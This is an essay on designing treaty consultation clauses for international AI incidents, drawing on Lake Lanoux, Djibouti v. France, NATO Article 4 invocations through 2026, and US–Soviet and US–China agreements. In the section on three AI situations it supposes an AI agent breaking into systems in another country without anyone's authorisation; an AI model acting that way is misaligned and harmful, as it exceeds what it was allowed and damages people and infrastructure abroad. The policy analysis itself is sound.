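# Who can trigger emergency consultation between states on AI incidents: one party alone or only both together

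## What a consultation clause requires and who can set it off

A consultation clause is an agreement between states to hold talks if a stated kind of problem arises, such as an accident, an attack or a suspected secret weapon. It does not commit them to any outcome. States have put such clauses in military alliances, arms control agreements between rivals and treaties on nuclear accidents. A consultation clause is also an obvious candidate for dealing with dangerous incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI), and its drafters have to decide early whether one state can start the talks alone or needs the other side to agree.

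Existing treaties differ on whether one party can trigger consultation alone. In a 1971 agreement meant to keep an accident from starting a nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union undertook to hold consultations "as mutually agreed", so neither could start them under that clause without the other's assent. Article 4 of the *North Atlantic Treaty*, NATO's 1949 founding text, requires members to consult whenever, "in the opinion of any of them", the territory, independence or security of a member is under threat, so any member can trigger consultation without the others' assent.

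The rule that makes the difference is the trigger: who may start a consultation, on what ground and by what step.

### The steps around a consultation

Diplomats use "consultation" loosely. NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4*, updated in September 2025, lists three things the term can cover: exchanging views, telling allies about a decision a government has already taken, and holding a discussion aimed at a common policy. A stricter definition is useful in an emergency because each kind of consultation places a different burden on the receiving state.

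Notification is the lightest obligation, since one state tells another about an event and neither has to discuss it further. A clarification request is a formal question about suspicious conduct, which the other state must answer by a deadline. In a consultation, the governments talk to each other, though a state can attend and listen without conceding anything. Inspection gives outsiders access to a site or its records, so they don't have to rely on the host's account of what is there. A decision commits the parties to act, for instance by halting an activity or sending help.

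Drafters were combining notice, complaint and inspection in one article long before nuclear weapons. In 1866 France and Spain signed an Additional Act on the waters they share in the Pyrenees, which was later central to the Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957). Under Article 11 of the Act, a state that planned works on a shared river had to notify the authorities across the border in advance, so that people downstream could lodge a claim in time. If the works were in a commune right beside the border, the other country's engineers could inspect the site together with those in charge. The article contained nothing about needing the neighbour's permission, and the two governments argued about that omission for decades.

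### Five questions to put to any trigger

Two clauses that look alike can work quite differently once a crisis comes. Five questions bring the differences out:

1. Who may invoke the clause?
2. On what standard: a proven event, a suspicion, one government's opinion?
3. Who can block it, and at which step?
4. What must the others then do? They might have to reply, attend, disclose information or admit inspectors.
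5. By when?

A consultation clause can use one of four kinds of trigger. With a unilateral trigger, one party's request is enough to start the process. With a mutually agreed trigger, all the parties concerned must consent each time. A threshold trigger requires a set number of states to support the request. With a third-party trigger, an international official or body decides whether the process starts. An agreement between only two states has just three distinct options, because a threshold of one is a unilateral trigger and a threshold of two is a mutually agreed one.

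The standard causes trouble, particularly when the text does not say who applies it. Article 11 of the 1866 Act covered works that "might change the course or the volume" of a river. In 1954 France announced a scheme that would return all the water it diverted, and concluded that the article did not apply because nothing would change for Spain. The Arbitral Tribunal rejected that reasoning. It held that the state planning the works cannot be the only one to decide whether they might do harm, and that the state that may be affected is "the sole judge of its interests" and can insist on notice. The same dispute could arise over an AI system. The developer's government might say that an incident had no effect abroad, while a foreign government might want to consult on whether it did.

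Article 4 sets no deadline for consultation. NATO does not need one because its members keep permanent delegations at the same headquarters and can meet at short notice. Two rival governments with no standing body between them would have to write a limit of hours or days into the text. Otherwise, a government could wait months and still keep its promise to consult.

A single agreement can also let one party act alone at one step and require agreement at another. Under the 1971 agreement, either side could request information from the other whenever it thought the risk of nuclear war warranted it, but consultation needed both. In NATO, by contrast, one ally alone can raise an issue for consultation, but the alliance takes all its decisions by consensus, so any member can block the action that ally wants. The terms "unilateral" and "consensual" therefore apply to individual steps rather than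 whole treaties.

### When one state's opinion is enough

"In the opinion of any of them" is a self-judging clause, meaning its condition is met as soon as a party considers it met. A self-judging clause differs from a unilateral trigger, though Article 4 is both. Article 12 of the North Atlantic Treaty is unilateral but not self-judging. Once the treaty had been in force for ten years, any member could request consultations on reviewing it, without having to judge that it was in danger. A state can also use a self-judging clause to refuse something as well as to start it.

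A refusal of that sort led to *Questions of Mutual Assistance (Judgment)* (2008), in which the International Court of Justice, the main judicial body of the United Nations, ruled on a dispute between Djibouti and France. The judgment shows what law can do about a government that is allowed to judge for itself. In November 2004 a judge in Djibouti asked France for the 35-volume file of its investigation into the death of Bernard Borrel. A 1986 convention between the two countries promised the widest measure of assistance in criminal cases, but Article 2(c) let a state refuse if it "considers" that helping would be likely to prejudice its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. The French investigating judge refused because the file contained documents from the French intelligence services, and she believed that handing it over would endanger the country's fundamental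 interests and the security of its agents.

Djibouti conceded that the clause gave France wide discretion but argued that France still had to act reasonably and in good faith. The court agreed that even a "very considerable discretion" is subject to the duty of good faith, which applies to the performance of every treaty. It then checked whether France's reasons fell within the grounds that the convention allowed, and whether the person who refused had the authority to do so under French law. It found for France on both points, and did not reassess the danger to French interests.

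This test is fairly lenient. In *Declaration of Judge Keith*, one member of the court drew on an earlier ruling for a fuller idea of good faith, under which the parties must apply a treaty reasonably and in a way that allows its purpose to be realised. A judge who applied that idea could ask whether a refusal leaves the treaty with any use, which is a harder question than whether the refusal cites a permitted ground.

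The International Court of Justice did find France in breach on one point. Article 17 of the convention required a state to give reasons for any refusal, and the French ambassador had written only that France was "not in a position to comply". The Court added that citing Article 2(c) alone would not have been enough either, because France owed "some brief further explanation". An explanation lets the refusing state show its good faith and may let the other side reword its request to avoid the obstacle.

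France kept the file despite the breach, and the court's finding against it was the only remedy. The court treated the duty to explain and the right to refuse as separate, and said that the two governments would have linked them expressly if they had meant to. Drafters who want a state to lose its right to refuse when it gives no reasons have to say so in the text.

Moreover, the International Court of Justice could hear Djibouti's case only because both states agreed to it. According to the court's summary of *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)* (2008), it could take no action on Djibouti's application until France consented to its jurisdiction, which France did for this dispute only. The North Atlantic Treaty names no court to review an ally's opinion that it is under threat.

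The clause in Djibouti's case excused a state from helping and did not summon anybody, so applying the reasoning to a consultation clause is an extension, though it seems a fair one. Good faith would require a government that invoked a self-judging trigger to have a sincere reason of the kind the clause mentions. An ally that called an Article 4 meeting over a tariff dispute would fail this test. A sincere fear would pass even if it was mistaken, which is presumably what the drafters wanted, since a government cannot be sure of a threat until it has talked to others. In most cases, no judge will be available to decide whether a request was abusive or just mistaken.

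### The sovereignty objection

France told the court in the Djibouti case that it was not for another state to determine how France should organise its own procedures. Most governments would object similarly about an AI laboratory in their territory, though the form of the objection differs with the kind of trigger.

The objection to a unilateral trigger is that it lets a rival summon a state to talks and accuse it. The request itself may do damage, because news of it will leak and the public will hear an accusation. A hostile government could call talks every month, or use them to seek technical secrets. The accused state can call talks too, which discourages some of this, but that offers little reassurance to the state with more secrets to lose.

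If both states must agree to consult, neither can be forced into talks, but the accused state gains a veto. The injured state then has a grievance about sovereignty, because something has happened on its territory and the government best placed to explain it can decline to discuss it. The accused state can also stall by agreeing in principle and then haggling over the agenda until the emergency has passed.

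A threshold trigger prevents a single rival from forcing a meeting, but whether one is held then depends more on alliances than on the facts. A small state with a real injury and few allies may never gather enough support, while a large bloc can do so whenever it likes. A third-party trigger leaves the decision to an official with less of a stake in the dispute. Governments dislike this because they do not control the official. The official often depends on those governments for information and may hesitate to offend them.

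Some of the alarm about unilateral triggers comes from confusing a duty to talk with a duty to obtain consent. The Lake Lanoux dispute was about this distinction. The lake, in the French Pyrenees, drains into Spain through the river Carol. France wanted to dam the lake, raising its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres, and divert the water towards another river to generate electricity. A tunnel would return the water to the Carol above the canal that supplied the Spanish town of Puigcerda. Spain said that France needed its prior agreement to build.

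The tribunal reasoned that if France needed Spain's agreement, Spain's "unconditional and arbitrary opposition" could stop France from acting on French territory, which would amount to a right of veto. States can accept such a restriction, but the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence that they had done so, and it found none in the treaties, in custom or in the diplomatic correspondence. The duty to give notice did not imply a veto either. If Spain's consent had been necessary, the drafters of 1866 would have had no need to mention notice, because nobody can obtain consent to a plan without disclosing it.

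France did owe Spain a genuine negotiation. The tribunal said a state could breach such a duty by breaking off the talks without justification, delaying abnormally, disregarding the agreed procedure, or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests. France had to do more than record Spain's protests and carry on. It had to look for ways to satisfy Spain's interests as far as its own allowed, although it could still prefer its own scheme at the end.

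France's record in the talks was fairly good. It first offered compensation without returning any water, then offered to return part of the water, then all of it, and later added a guaranteed minimum of 20 million cubic metres. In March 1956 it offered to time the flow to suit Spanish irrigation, but the Spanish delegation declined to discuss this because it considered any diversion unacceptable. The French plan changed a great deal even though Spain had no veto. This is decent evidence that consultation can be worth having without a veto, but the process took almost forty years, with a long gap in the middle, which is too slow for an emergency.

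The award also treats a duty to consult as separate from a duty to pause. In 1949 France and Spain had agreed to leave the lake as it was until they jointly decided otherwise, while a commission of engineers studied the matter. Spain read this as an open-ended freeze. The Arbitral Tribunal held that the promise lasted only as long as the commission did useful work, and the commission had done none. A promise to wait until the two states agreed would have given away France's freedom to negotiate, and the tribunal would not presume that France had made one. When France agreed to a new commission in 1955, it set a limit of three months. A government that wants a foreign laboratory to suspend a training run during consultations would need a separate promise to suspend it, preferably with an end date.

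Spain also feared the power that the dam would give France over the river, whatever France promised. The tribunal replied that technology had given states many new means of breaking their pledges, but that this risk had not so far required them to get permission to possess such means from the states they might threaten. By the same reasoning, a government cannot claim a say over a rival's AI system merely because the system could be used to hurt it. The two governments would first have to agree on a limit. The analogy is limited, since the tribunal was interpreting one particular border treaty and neither side doubted the other's good faith, whereas governments that suspect each other of secret programmes will not assume it.

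### The verification objection

Consultation was also easier in the Lake Lanoux case because everybody could see the lake. Talks about hidden conduct are harder. Sceptics argue that they may settle nothing if the participants have no access to the facts, because the accused state can attend and deny everything. They also argue that the accusing state may be unable to prove its suspicion without revealing how it got its information. Showing an intercepted message or an informant's report could mean losing the source.

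The Borrel file shows how thoroughly secrecy can block an inquiry. France said that some 25 declassified intelligence notes had shaped the investigation and that their contents ran through the whole file, so removing the notes would not be enough. The investigating judge had not explained this when she refused to share the file, and the International Court of Justice learned of it only from France's pleadings. Djibouti asked for at least a redacted copy, but the Court, which decided the case without seeing the file, declined to order one, partly because it did not know what the file contained.

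No rule about who may start the talks obliges a state to provide facts. A treaty would need duties to answer, disclose or admit inspectors to do that, and these fall under the fourth question. Some weapons treaties impose such duties, with voting rules that decide whether an inspection goes ahead.

The choice of standard can ease the worry about exposing intelligence sources. Under a self-judging clause, a government can call a meeting based on its own opinion and keep its evidence secret. If the clause demands proof, the government must choose between protecting its informant and using its right to be heard. Defenders of sovereignty object most to letting a rival summon their state on its word alone, but this is also what protects intelligence. A drafter can reduce the conflict by requiring a short explanation without proof, which is roughly what the court expected of France, but probably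 cannot remove it entirely.

### Three AI situations

How much these objections matter depends on the kind of incident. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on computers with little human direction, breaks into systems in another country without anyone's authorisation. The injured government knows it has been hit, but the records that explain why are probably in the state of origin, where the incident began or the responsible developer is based. The government there may be just as surprised and quite willing to talk. Its willingness is less certain in cases of deliberate serious misuse. If a criminal group uses an AI system to attack a foreign power grid or to help make a pathogen, the state of origin may want to catch the culprits or may be sheltering them, and the victim cannot tell which from the damage alone. Covert training means training an AI system in secret,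 in breach of a limit or reporting duty that the states have already agreed on. It may leave no damage and no victim, only a suspicion in a foreign intelligence service, and a government hiding such a project has no reason to consent to talks about it.

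## NATO Article 4: any ally may call a consultation

NATO members have invoked Article 4, which lets any ally call a consultation, nine times since 1949. Those cases are enough to test, at least among allies, the fear that states will abuse a trigger each can use alone.

Under Article 4, NATO members "will consult together" whenever any one of them believes there is a threat to "the territorial integrity, political independence or security of any of the Parties". A member can request consultation over a threat to another member, and it does not have to wait for an attack. Article 4 also has no geographical limit, unlike Article 5, the collective defence clause, which applies only to an armed attack in Europe or North America.

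An ally's own government first decides whether to request a consultation. In Bulgaria, the cabinet would decide, led by the prime minister and foreign minister and in coordination with the president, according to Vesti.bg's *Войната до брега ни*. The government then sends a formal request to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, where the secretary general chairs a meeting of ambassadors from all 32 members. The ambassadors do not vote on whether to hold the meeting. At the meeting, they exchange intelligence, assess the danger and look for a common position.

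The other members must discuss the matter with the requesting state. NATO encourages them to respond, but Article 4 does not oblige them to disclose anything or to send help. Because NATO decides by consensus, any member can still block the action the meeting was called to consider, even though it could not block the meeting. Some governments found even the duty to consult rather burdensome. When the council adopted a resolution on political consultation in 1954, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, supported it on the understanding that common sense would limit it. He said that in a sudden emergency, acting mattered more than discussing.

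Article III of the ANZUS treaty, which Australia, New Zealand and the United States signed in 1951, has almost the same wording as Article 4, including the phrase about the opinion of any party, but covers only threats in the Pacific. ANZUS has no permanent council of ambassadors, so after a request the parties would first have to arrange a meeting of ministers or their deputies.

### The nine invocations

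| Date | Requesting state | Ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2003 | Turkey | Possible attack arising from war in Iraq | Defensive measures, including Operation Display Deterrence |
| 22 June 2012 | Turkey | Syrian air defences shot down a Turkish jet | Consultation, no deployment |
| 3 October 2012 | Turkey | Syrian shells killed five Turkish civilians | Patriot air defence missiles, after a further Turkish request on 21 November |
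| 3 March 2014 | Poland | Russia's actions in Ukraine | Consultation and a statement of solidarity |
| 26 July 2015 | Turkey | Terrorist attacks | Statement of solidarity |
| 28 February 2020 | Turkey | Air strikes killed Turkish soldiers in Idlib, Syria | Consultation, no action |
| 24 February 2022 | Bulgaria, Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Slovakia | Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine | NATO activated its defence plans and reinforced its eastern members |
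| 10 September 2025 | Poland | Russian drones entered Polish airspace | Operation Eastern Sentry |
| September 2025 (council met on the 23rd) | Estonia | Three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace | Council statement warning Russia |

No ally appears to have invoked Article 4 a tenth time by early December 2026. KP.RU's *Rapporteur*, relaying a November 2026 report by the outlet Rapporteur, counts three uses by Russia's neighbours since the war in Ukraine began. That count matches the joint request of 2022 and the two requests of September 2025.

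The results of consultations vary. After the Idlib strikes, NATO consulted but did nothing further, according to DW's *What are NATO Articles 4 and 5?* (2022). In June 2012, Turkey soon announced that it would settle the matter only through diplomacy, according to Коммерсантъ's *Как применялась 4-я статья устава НАТО*. Turkey made its 2015 request partly to tell its allies about measures it was already taking.

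### Turkey in February 2003

Turkey made the first request during a dispute among the allies over its defence. In January 2003 the United States, which was preparing to invade Iraq, asked NATO to plan for the defence of Turkey in case Iraq struck back. France, Germany and Belgium agreed that Turkey deserved protection but objected to the timing, because UN weapons inspectors were still working in Iraq and military planning would suggest that the allies had given up on them. The secretary general put the proposal to the members under a procedure that treats silence as consent. On 10 February France and Belgium objected, with German support, and Turkey invoked Article 4 the same day.

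The request formally put the threat to Turkey before the council, but it could not make the three governments agree to the planning, and they refused for six more days.

The allies got around the deadlock by moving the decision to the Defence Planning Committee. France had no seat there because it had left NATO's integrated military structure in 1966, so the other members could take military decisions without it. On 16 February Germany and Belgium dropped their objections in the committee, which then authorised the planning. NATO ran Operation Display Deterrence from the end of that month until early May, and its measures included Patriot missiles.

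If Turkey had needed the others' consent to hold the talks, the three governments could have refused the meeting as well as the plan, though there is little sign that they wanted to. Turkey's right to call the talks did not settle the dispute. Turkey got its missiles because NATO had a second body with a different membership. Two rival states would have nowhere else to take the matter if one of them refused to act.

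### Poland in September 2025

NATO handled Poland's request of 10 September 2025 much faster. Drones had crossed into Polish airspace overnight during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Коммерсантъ puts the number at 19. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the first crossed at about 11:30 p.m. and the last at about 6:30 a.m. Polish and other allied aircraft shot down several of them. The council met the same day Poland asked for consultations, within hours of the last crossing. Two days later NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation that moved more aircraft and air defences to its eastern flank.

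Russian MiG-31 fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace on Friday 19 September, and the council met the following Tuesday, according to Reporter.gr's *Ηχηρή προειδοποίηση του ΝΑΤΟ στη Ρωσία για την «πρόκληση» στην Εσθονία*. Russia's defence ministry denied that its aircraft had crossed the border. If Article 4 required a proven violation, a reluctant ally might have used that denial to delay the meeting, but Estonia's own opinion was enough. The council held Russia fully responsible and told it to stop.

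Poland chose not to invoke Article 4 after a worse incident on 20 November 2026, when three Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles fell in the south-east of the country. Deputy defence minister Paweł Zalewski said Poland had asked for a council meeting to strengthen its air defences, but as part of ordinary consultations, according to Fakti.bg's *NATO discusses Russia’s violation of Polish airspace*. The council met on 23 November, and NATO promised Poland a surveillance aircraft, as Prompt Media's *NATO trimite o aeronavă AWACS în Polonia* (2026) reported.

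So Poland got a meeting and some help without invoking Article 4, though after three days rather than a few hours. The delay included a weekend, and two incidents are too few to tell how much a formal request speeds things up. They do suggest that Article 4 is partly a way for an ally to raise the alarm in public, since it can get a meeting without a formal request.

Poland then asked its allies to consider destroying Russian missiles and drones before they arrived, possibly over Ukraine. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, answered that there was "no consensus on this", as ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026) reported. On 2 December the alliance's foreign ministers could not agree on a joint statement to Russia, according to Digi24's *NATO, divizată în privința unui răspuns mai ferm la provocările Rusiei*. Formally invoking Article 4 would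 hardly have changed that, because the same 32 governments would still have had to agree.

### Whether a free trigger invites overuse

NATO members have requested Article 4 consultations nine times in more than 76 years, which is not many given that a growing number of states could do so whenever they felt threatened. They made no requests in the first half-century, including during the Suez crisis of 1956, which bitterly divided France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Since 2003 they have averaged roughly one every two and a half years, and Turkey has made five. An expert quoted in CP24's *Explaining NATO's Article 4 after Estonia sought consultations over Russian airspace violation* (2025) called the requests relatively rare but increasing in recent years.

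No member has used Article 4 to harass another, and all nine requests also had serious grounds: a war in a neighboring country, deadly attacks, or military aircraft and drones in airspace they had no permission to enter. Even the 2015 request, which looks the most like a courtesy because Turkey partly wanted to brief its allies, followed a suicide bombing that killed more than 30 people in the town of Suruc, as International Business Times' *What Is NATO's Article 4?* reported.

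After two Article 4 requests in a fortnight in September 2025, members held back in 2026, though they had plenty of occasions to make more. In May a Russian drone hit a block of flats in the Romanian city of Galați and injured two people, according to Το Βήμα's *Τι είναι το άρθρο 4 του ΝΑΤΟ και γιατί η Ρουμανία σκέφτεται* (2026). Romania's foreign minister, Oana Țoiu, said the strike justified using Article 4 but called its application "a joint decision", according to Online.ua's *Romania calls on NATO to invoke Article 4 after Russian attack*. That is wrong as a reading of the treaty, since Romania could have made the request alone, but she may have meant that Romania wanted to line up support first. In October, before the missiles in Poland, drones hit merchant ships in the Black Sea, two of them in Bulgaria's exclusive economic zone, and Bulgarians debated a request.

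Uncertainty about US support may be part of the explanation. Defence24's *Russian missiles in Poland. Allies cautious over NATO Article 4* summarises a Reuters report that some European members held back because they did not know how much support the United States would give. A government that publicly calls for help and gets a weak response shows its enemy that its allies may not back it.

NATO's own staff may also have discouraged requests. The secretary general's office advised members to invoke Article 4 less often, for fear that it would lose its force, according to diplomats cited by Rapporteur and relayed in Unser Mitteleuropa's *NATO rät Mitgliedstaaten zu Zurückhaltung bei Krisenkonsultationen*. One source added that each invocation puts NATO under pressure to propose a solution or take a public position. These accounts are second-hand and come from unnamed sources, so they deserve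 some caution. If they are right, NATO's officials worry about overuse, though they seem to have a very low threshold for what counts as overuse. In September 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen proposed a similar mechanism for the European Union, so she evidently did not think the design had failed.

NATO allies used their right to call consultations sparingly, which is therefore evidence against the usual objection that states would overuse such a right. By 2026 the greater danger was probably that a state with good reason to call a consultation would hesitate.

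### Cyberattacks and AI incidents as grounds

NATO's explanation of Article 4 mentions neither cyberattacks nor AI, and none of the nine requests was based on either. This probably matters little, because members can bring "any issue of concern" to the council, especially one that affects a member's security. CEPA's *A Neglected Younger Sibling* observes that the article has in practice already extended to terrorism and organised crime. At their 2014 summit in Wales, NATO's leaders also accepted that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, to be decided case by case. If an event might count as an armed attack under Article 5, it can surely count as a threat under Article 4.

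Under Article 4, an ally could ask for a meeting if a foreign AI agent damaged its hospitals or power grid and the ally believed its security was at stake. It would not have to prove who released the agent or that anyone meant it to attack. This is an inference from the article's wording, and no ally has requested a meeting on these grounds.

### How far the record carries over to rivals

NATO consultations differ from those between two rivals mainly in who attends. In all nine cases the alleged threat came from outside the alliance, from Iraq, Syria, Russia or terrorist groups, so the requesting state was talking to potential helpers. Article 4 doesn't prevent a member from invoking it over another member's conduct, but none has done so. Between the United States and China, for example, the state receiving the request would usually be the one under suspicion. Russia denied the flight over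 Estonia, but the council could discuss the matter without Russia present, whereas in a channel between two rivals the accused state would attend and the meeting would begin with its denial.

The small number of requests also offers only limited reassurance about how often rivals would use a similar trigger. Allied officials meet daily, so they can deal with most problems before anyone needs to invoke a treaty. In June 2026, for instance, the council discussed Black Sea security, and Yeniçağ's *NATO'dan Karadeniz'de güvenlik zirvesi* mentions no Article 4 request. Rivals have fewer ordinary meetings. If the formal trigger were their main way of getting an answer, they might use it far more often than NATO allies do, and a high count would not prove abuse.

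An ally that raises a false alarm also loses credibility with the others. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and the Polish government considered invoking Article 4. It held off as the evidence began to point to a stray Ukrainian air defence missile. Poland has a strong reason to be careful because it needs its allies to believe its next warning. A rival government has less credibility with the other side to protect, and it might even gain at home from making an accusation. It would still have some reason for restraint if it expected to need the channel itself one day, but a weaker one than a country that depends on an ally's army.

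Shared intelligence also makes the talks more productive. The missiles that fell in November 2026 landed on Polish soil, so Polish investigators had the wreckage and could give Poland's allies a sounder account. The military had first reported two missiles and a drone, but prosecutors corrected this to three missiles on 22 November, a day before the council met. After an AI incident, the evidence may be in the other country. NATO can manage without a duty to hand over evidence because its members mostly want to help each other.

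Turkey's request in 2003 did not oblige France to approve anything. This part of NATO's record applies fairly well to AI incidents, and it should ease the fear that a request binds the state receiving it. It is less reassuring to a government that objects to being summoned by a rival at all, and nine meetings among allies cannot show how such a government would behave.

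## Rival powers: the US–Soviet agreements of 1971 and 1973 and the US–China maritime agreement of 1998

The United States also has consultation agreements with rivals, which are a closer match than NATO's Article 4 for two governments that distrust each other. It signed two with the Soviet Union, in 1971 and 1973, to keep an accident or crisis from turning into nuclear war. It signed a third with China in 1998 to prevent accidents between ships and aircraft at sea. None of the three clearly lets one government summon the other to talks.

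### The three texts

The 1971 agreement grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which Washington and Moscow first negotiated limits on their nuclear arsenals. One working group dealt with exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another with improving the hotline between the two capitals, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The worry was that a technical fault, a human error or a misread incident could set off a war despite every precaution, as the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) explains.

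The 1971 agreement requires each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, if the incident could create a risk of war. The same duty applies when a side's missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference.

Article 7 provides for consultation on less urgent matters, such as how the agreement is working and whether to amend it. Requiring both sides to agree to these consultations therefore does little harm in an emergency, when a government can still send a warning or ask a question on its own. The more serious gap is that the agreement does not expressly oblige either side to answer the other's questions.

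President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the second agreement in Washington on 22 June 1973. Its Article IV, printed in the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war* (1973), goes much further than the first agreement. If relations between the two powers "appear to involve the risk of a nuclear conflict", both powers "shall immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert the risk. The duty also applies if either power's relations with other countries appear to carry that risk, or if quarrels between third countries might draw the two powers into a nuclear war.

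The 1998 agreement, between the two countries' defence ministries, is more modest. The *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, provides for annual meetings, expert working groups and special meetings on particular concerns.

| Clause | Who starts it | Ground | Who can block it | What the other side owes | Deadline |
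|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, notification | The side with the incident or the warning | Possible risk of nuclear war | Nobody | Nothing further | Immediately |
| 1971, request for information | Either side | Its own view that the request would help avert war | Nobody | No express duty to answer | None |
| 1971, consultation | Both together | How the agreement is working, or amendments | Either side | Talks, once agreed | None |
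| 1973, urgent consultation | Not stated | An apparent risk of nuclear war | Not stated | Talks and every effort to avert the risk | Immediately |
| 1998, annual meeting | The calendar, with an agreed agenda | None needed | Either side, by withholding agreement on the agenda | Attendance, or written notice that it cannot attend | Yearly |
| 1998, special meeting | Both together | A specific concern about activities at sea | Either side | Nothing until it agrees to meet | None |

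### Who judges the risk of nuclear war?

Article IV of the 1973 agreement is ambiguous because it does not specify to whom the risk must "appear". If both governments must see the risk, either can avoid talks by claiming that there is no danger, so the trigger in effect requires mutual agreement. If one government's alarm is enough, the trigger is unilateral and close to self-judging. The standard could also be objective, so that the duty to consult begins when any sensible observer would see the risk, but the agreement names no court or council to decide when that is.

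Neither the wording nor the purpose of the 1973 agreement settles whether one party alone can trigger consultation. The wording offers some support for requiring more than one side's opinion. In 1971 the same two governments had let each party request information when this was warranted "in its view", so they knew how to write a self-judging clause, but they left the phrase out in 1973. The agreement's purpose, however, favours letting one party act alone. Nuclear crises are most dangerous when one side fails to see how its behaviour looks to the other, and a clause that requires both sides to be alarmed is useless in that case.

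The agreement also contains no procedure for consultation, and does not mention a request, a venue, a level of official or a standing body. Because neither side has to make a request, it is unclear when the duty to consult "immediately" begins. Publicity is about the only pressure available after a breach, since Article V leaves each side free to inform the UN Security Council, the UN secretary-general and other governments about consultations under Article IV. Article VI leaves the right of self-defence and each side's obligations to its allies untouched.

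The United States wanted to keep other countries out of the agreement. After the signing, the Soviets approached Britain about joining. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* urged Washington to tell Moscow firmly that the agreement was bilateral and that neither side should seek endorsements from other countries without the other's full consent. Iklé was mainly concerned about diplomatic mischief at the United Nations. A third country could not make the superpowers consult, even though Article IV covered disputes that might involve it.

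It is hard to imagine a penalty for failing to talk that would deter a government prepared to risk nuclear war. Nixon seems to have recognized this. On the day he signed the agreement, he told his press secretary that every war starts by breaking a treaty.

### The October 1973 war

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, fifteen weeks after the signing. The Soviet Union backed the Arab states and the United States backed Israel.

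Soviet leaders learned of the decision for war a few days before the attack and began to evacuate their advisers' families, but they did not know the hour until the morning of the attack, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Afterwards they were not very open with Washington about what they had known. Whether their silence broke Article IV depends on how its unclear standard is read. The war was regional and fought with conventional weapons, but the two superpowers' involvement made it a likely way for a nuclear conflict to start.

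The two sides came closest to the urgent consultations described in Article IV two weeks later, once Israel was winning. On 19 October Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that the situation was becoming more and more dangerous, and asked him to send the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, to Moscow. Kissinger met Brezhnev there the next evening, and by the end of 21 October they had drafted a ceasefire resolution for the Security Council.

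Kissinger was in less of a hurry than this suggests. Before leaving, he told American defence and intelligence chiefs that the trip would delay a ceasefire by a few days, which suited him because Israel was still advancing. According to the National Security Archive, he then told the Soviets several times that he had to check with Washington, and cabled the US ambassador at the United Nations to "proceed at a deliberate pace". He had hoped to use consultation with the president as an excuse for delay, and was dismayed when Nixon gave him full authority to negotiate. On his way home he told the Israelis in Tel Aviv that Washington would not protest violently if their forces moved during the night while he was flying, and he later wrote that he might have emboldened them.

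Kissinger used the talks to buy time, and Article IV would have done little to prevent this because he still attended promptly, negotiated and reached agreement. The duty to "make every effort" to avert the risk might prohibit such conduct, but the Soviets could not have proved a breach then because the evidence was in secret American cables.

Israel continued to advance after the ceasefire and was soon threatening to destroy the Egyptian Third Army. On 23 October Brezhnev (1973) used the hotline to send *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*. The first copy reached Washington at 12:36 p.m. Nixon replied 34 minutes later, at 1:10 p.m., promising to insist that Israel respect the ceasefire and asking the Soviets to speak to the Egyptians. The fighting continued after this exchange.

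### The letter and the alert

The most dangerous message arrived at 10 p.m. the next day. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, Brezhnev (1973) proposed that the two powers urgently send troops to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire. If Nixon found it impossible to act jointly, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". Brezhnev asked for an immediate and clear reply.

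At 10:20 p.m. Kissinger spoke by telephone with Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff. Both believed that the Soviets were exploiting the Watergate scandal, which had left Nixon facing impeachment. Kissinger doubted that the Soviets would have challenged "a functioning President". He met other senior officials soon afterwards, and at 11:55 p.m. they sent a message to the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, to persuade him to withdraw his invitation to Soviet troops.

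That night the United States also put its forces on DEFCON 3, a raised state of readiness. The Nixon Foundation (2014) credits the president with the decision, while the National Security Archive says Kissinger and the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, gave the order. The Office of the Historian's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973* records that Nixon's reply to Brezhnev reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m. Washington took more than seven and a half hours to answer a letter that asked for an immediate reply, and it alerted its forces before replying.

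The order of events was deliberate. Nixon wrote in his memoirs that words were not making the point and that "we needed action, even the shock of a military alert". If American leaders believed nuclear war was a real possibility, they had to begin urgent consultations with Moscow at once, on a unilateral reading of Article IV. They might have answered that the letter delivered at dawn was a consultation. This would have been hard to refute, because the text does not specify how quickly a party must reply or what it may do beforehand.

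In his reply, Nixon cited Article II of the agreement, under which the parties refrain from the threat or use of force in circumstances that may endanger peace. He told Brezhnev that unilateral Soviet action would violate it, but did not present his own message as required by Article IV. Brezhnev had not mentioned the agreement in his letter of 24 October, and had appealed instead to a looser "understanding" that the two powers would act jointly.

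The crisis eased within a day. Brezhnev answered that he had sent 70 people to Cairo to observe the ceasefire and would gladly have them cooperate with American observers. The Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin (1973), reported in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* that Kissinger was plainly satisfied and admitted he had hoped for this reaction without being sure of it. Sadat withdrew his request for Soviet troops, and the Security Council approved a UN force without troops from the Council's permanent members.

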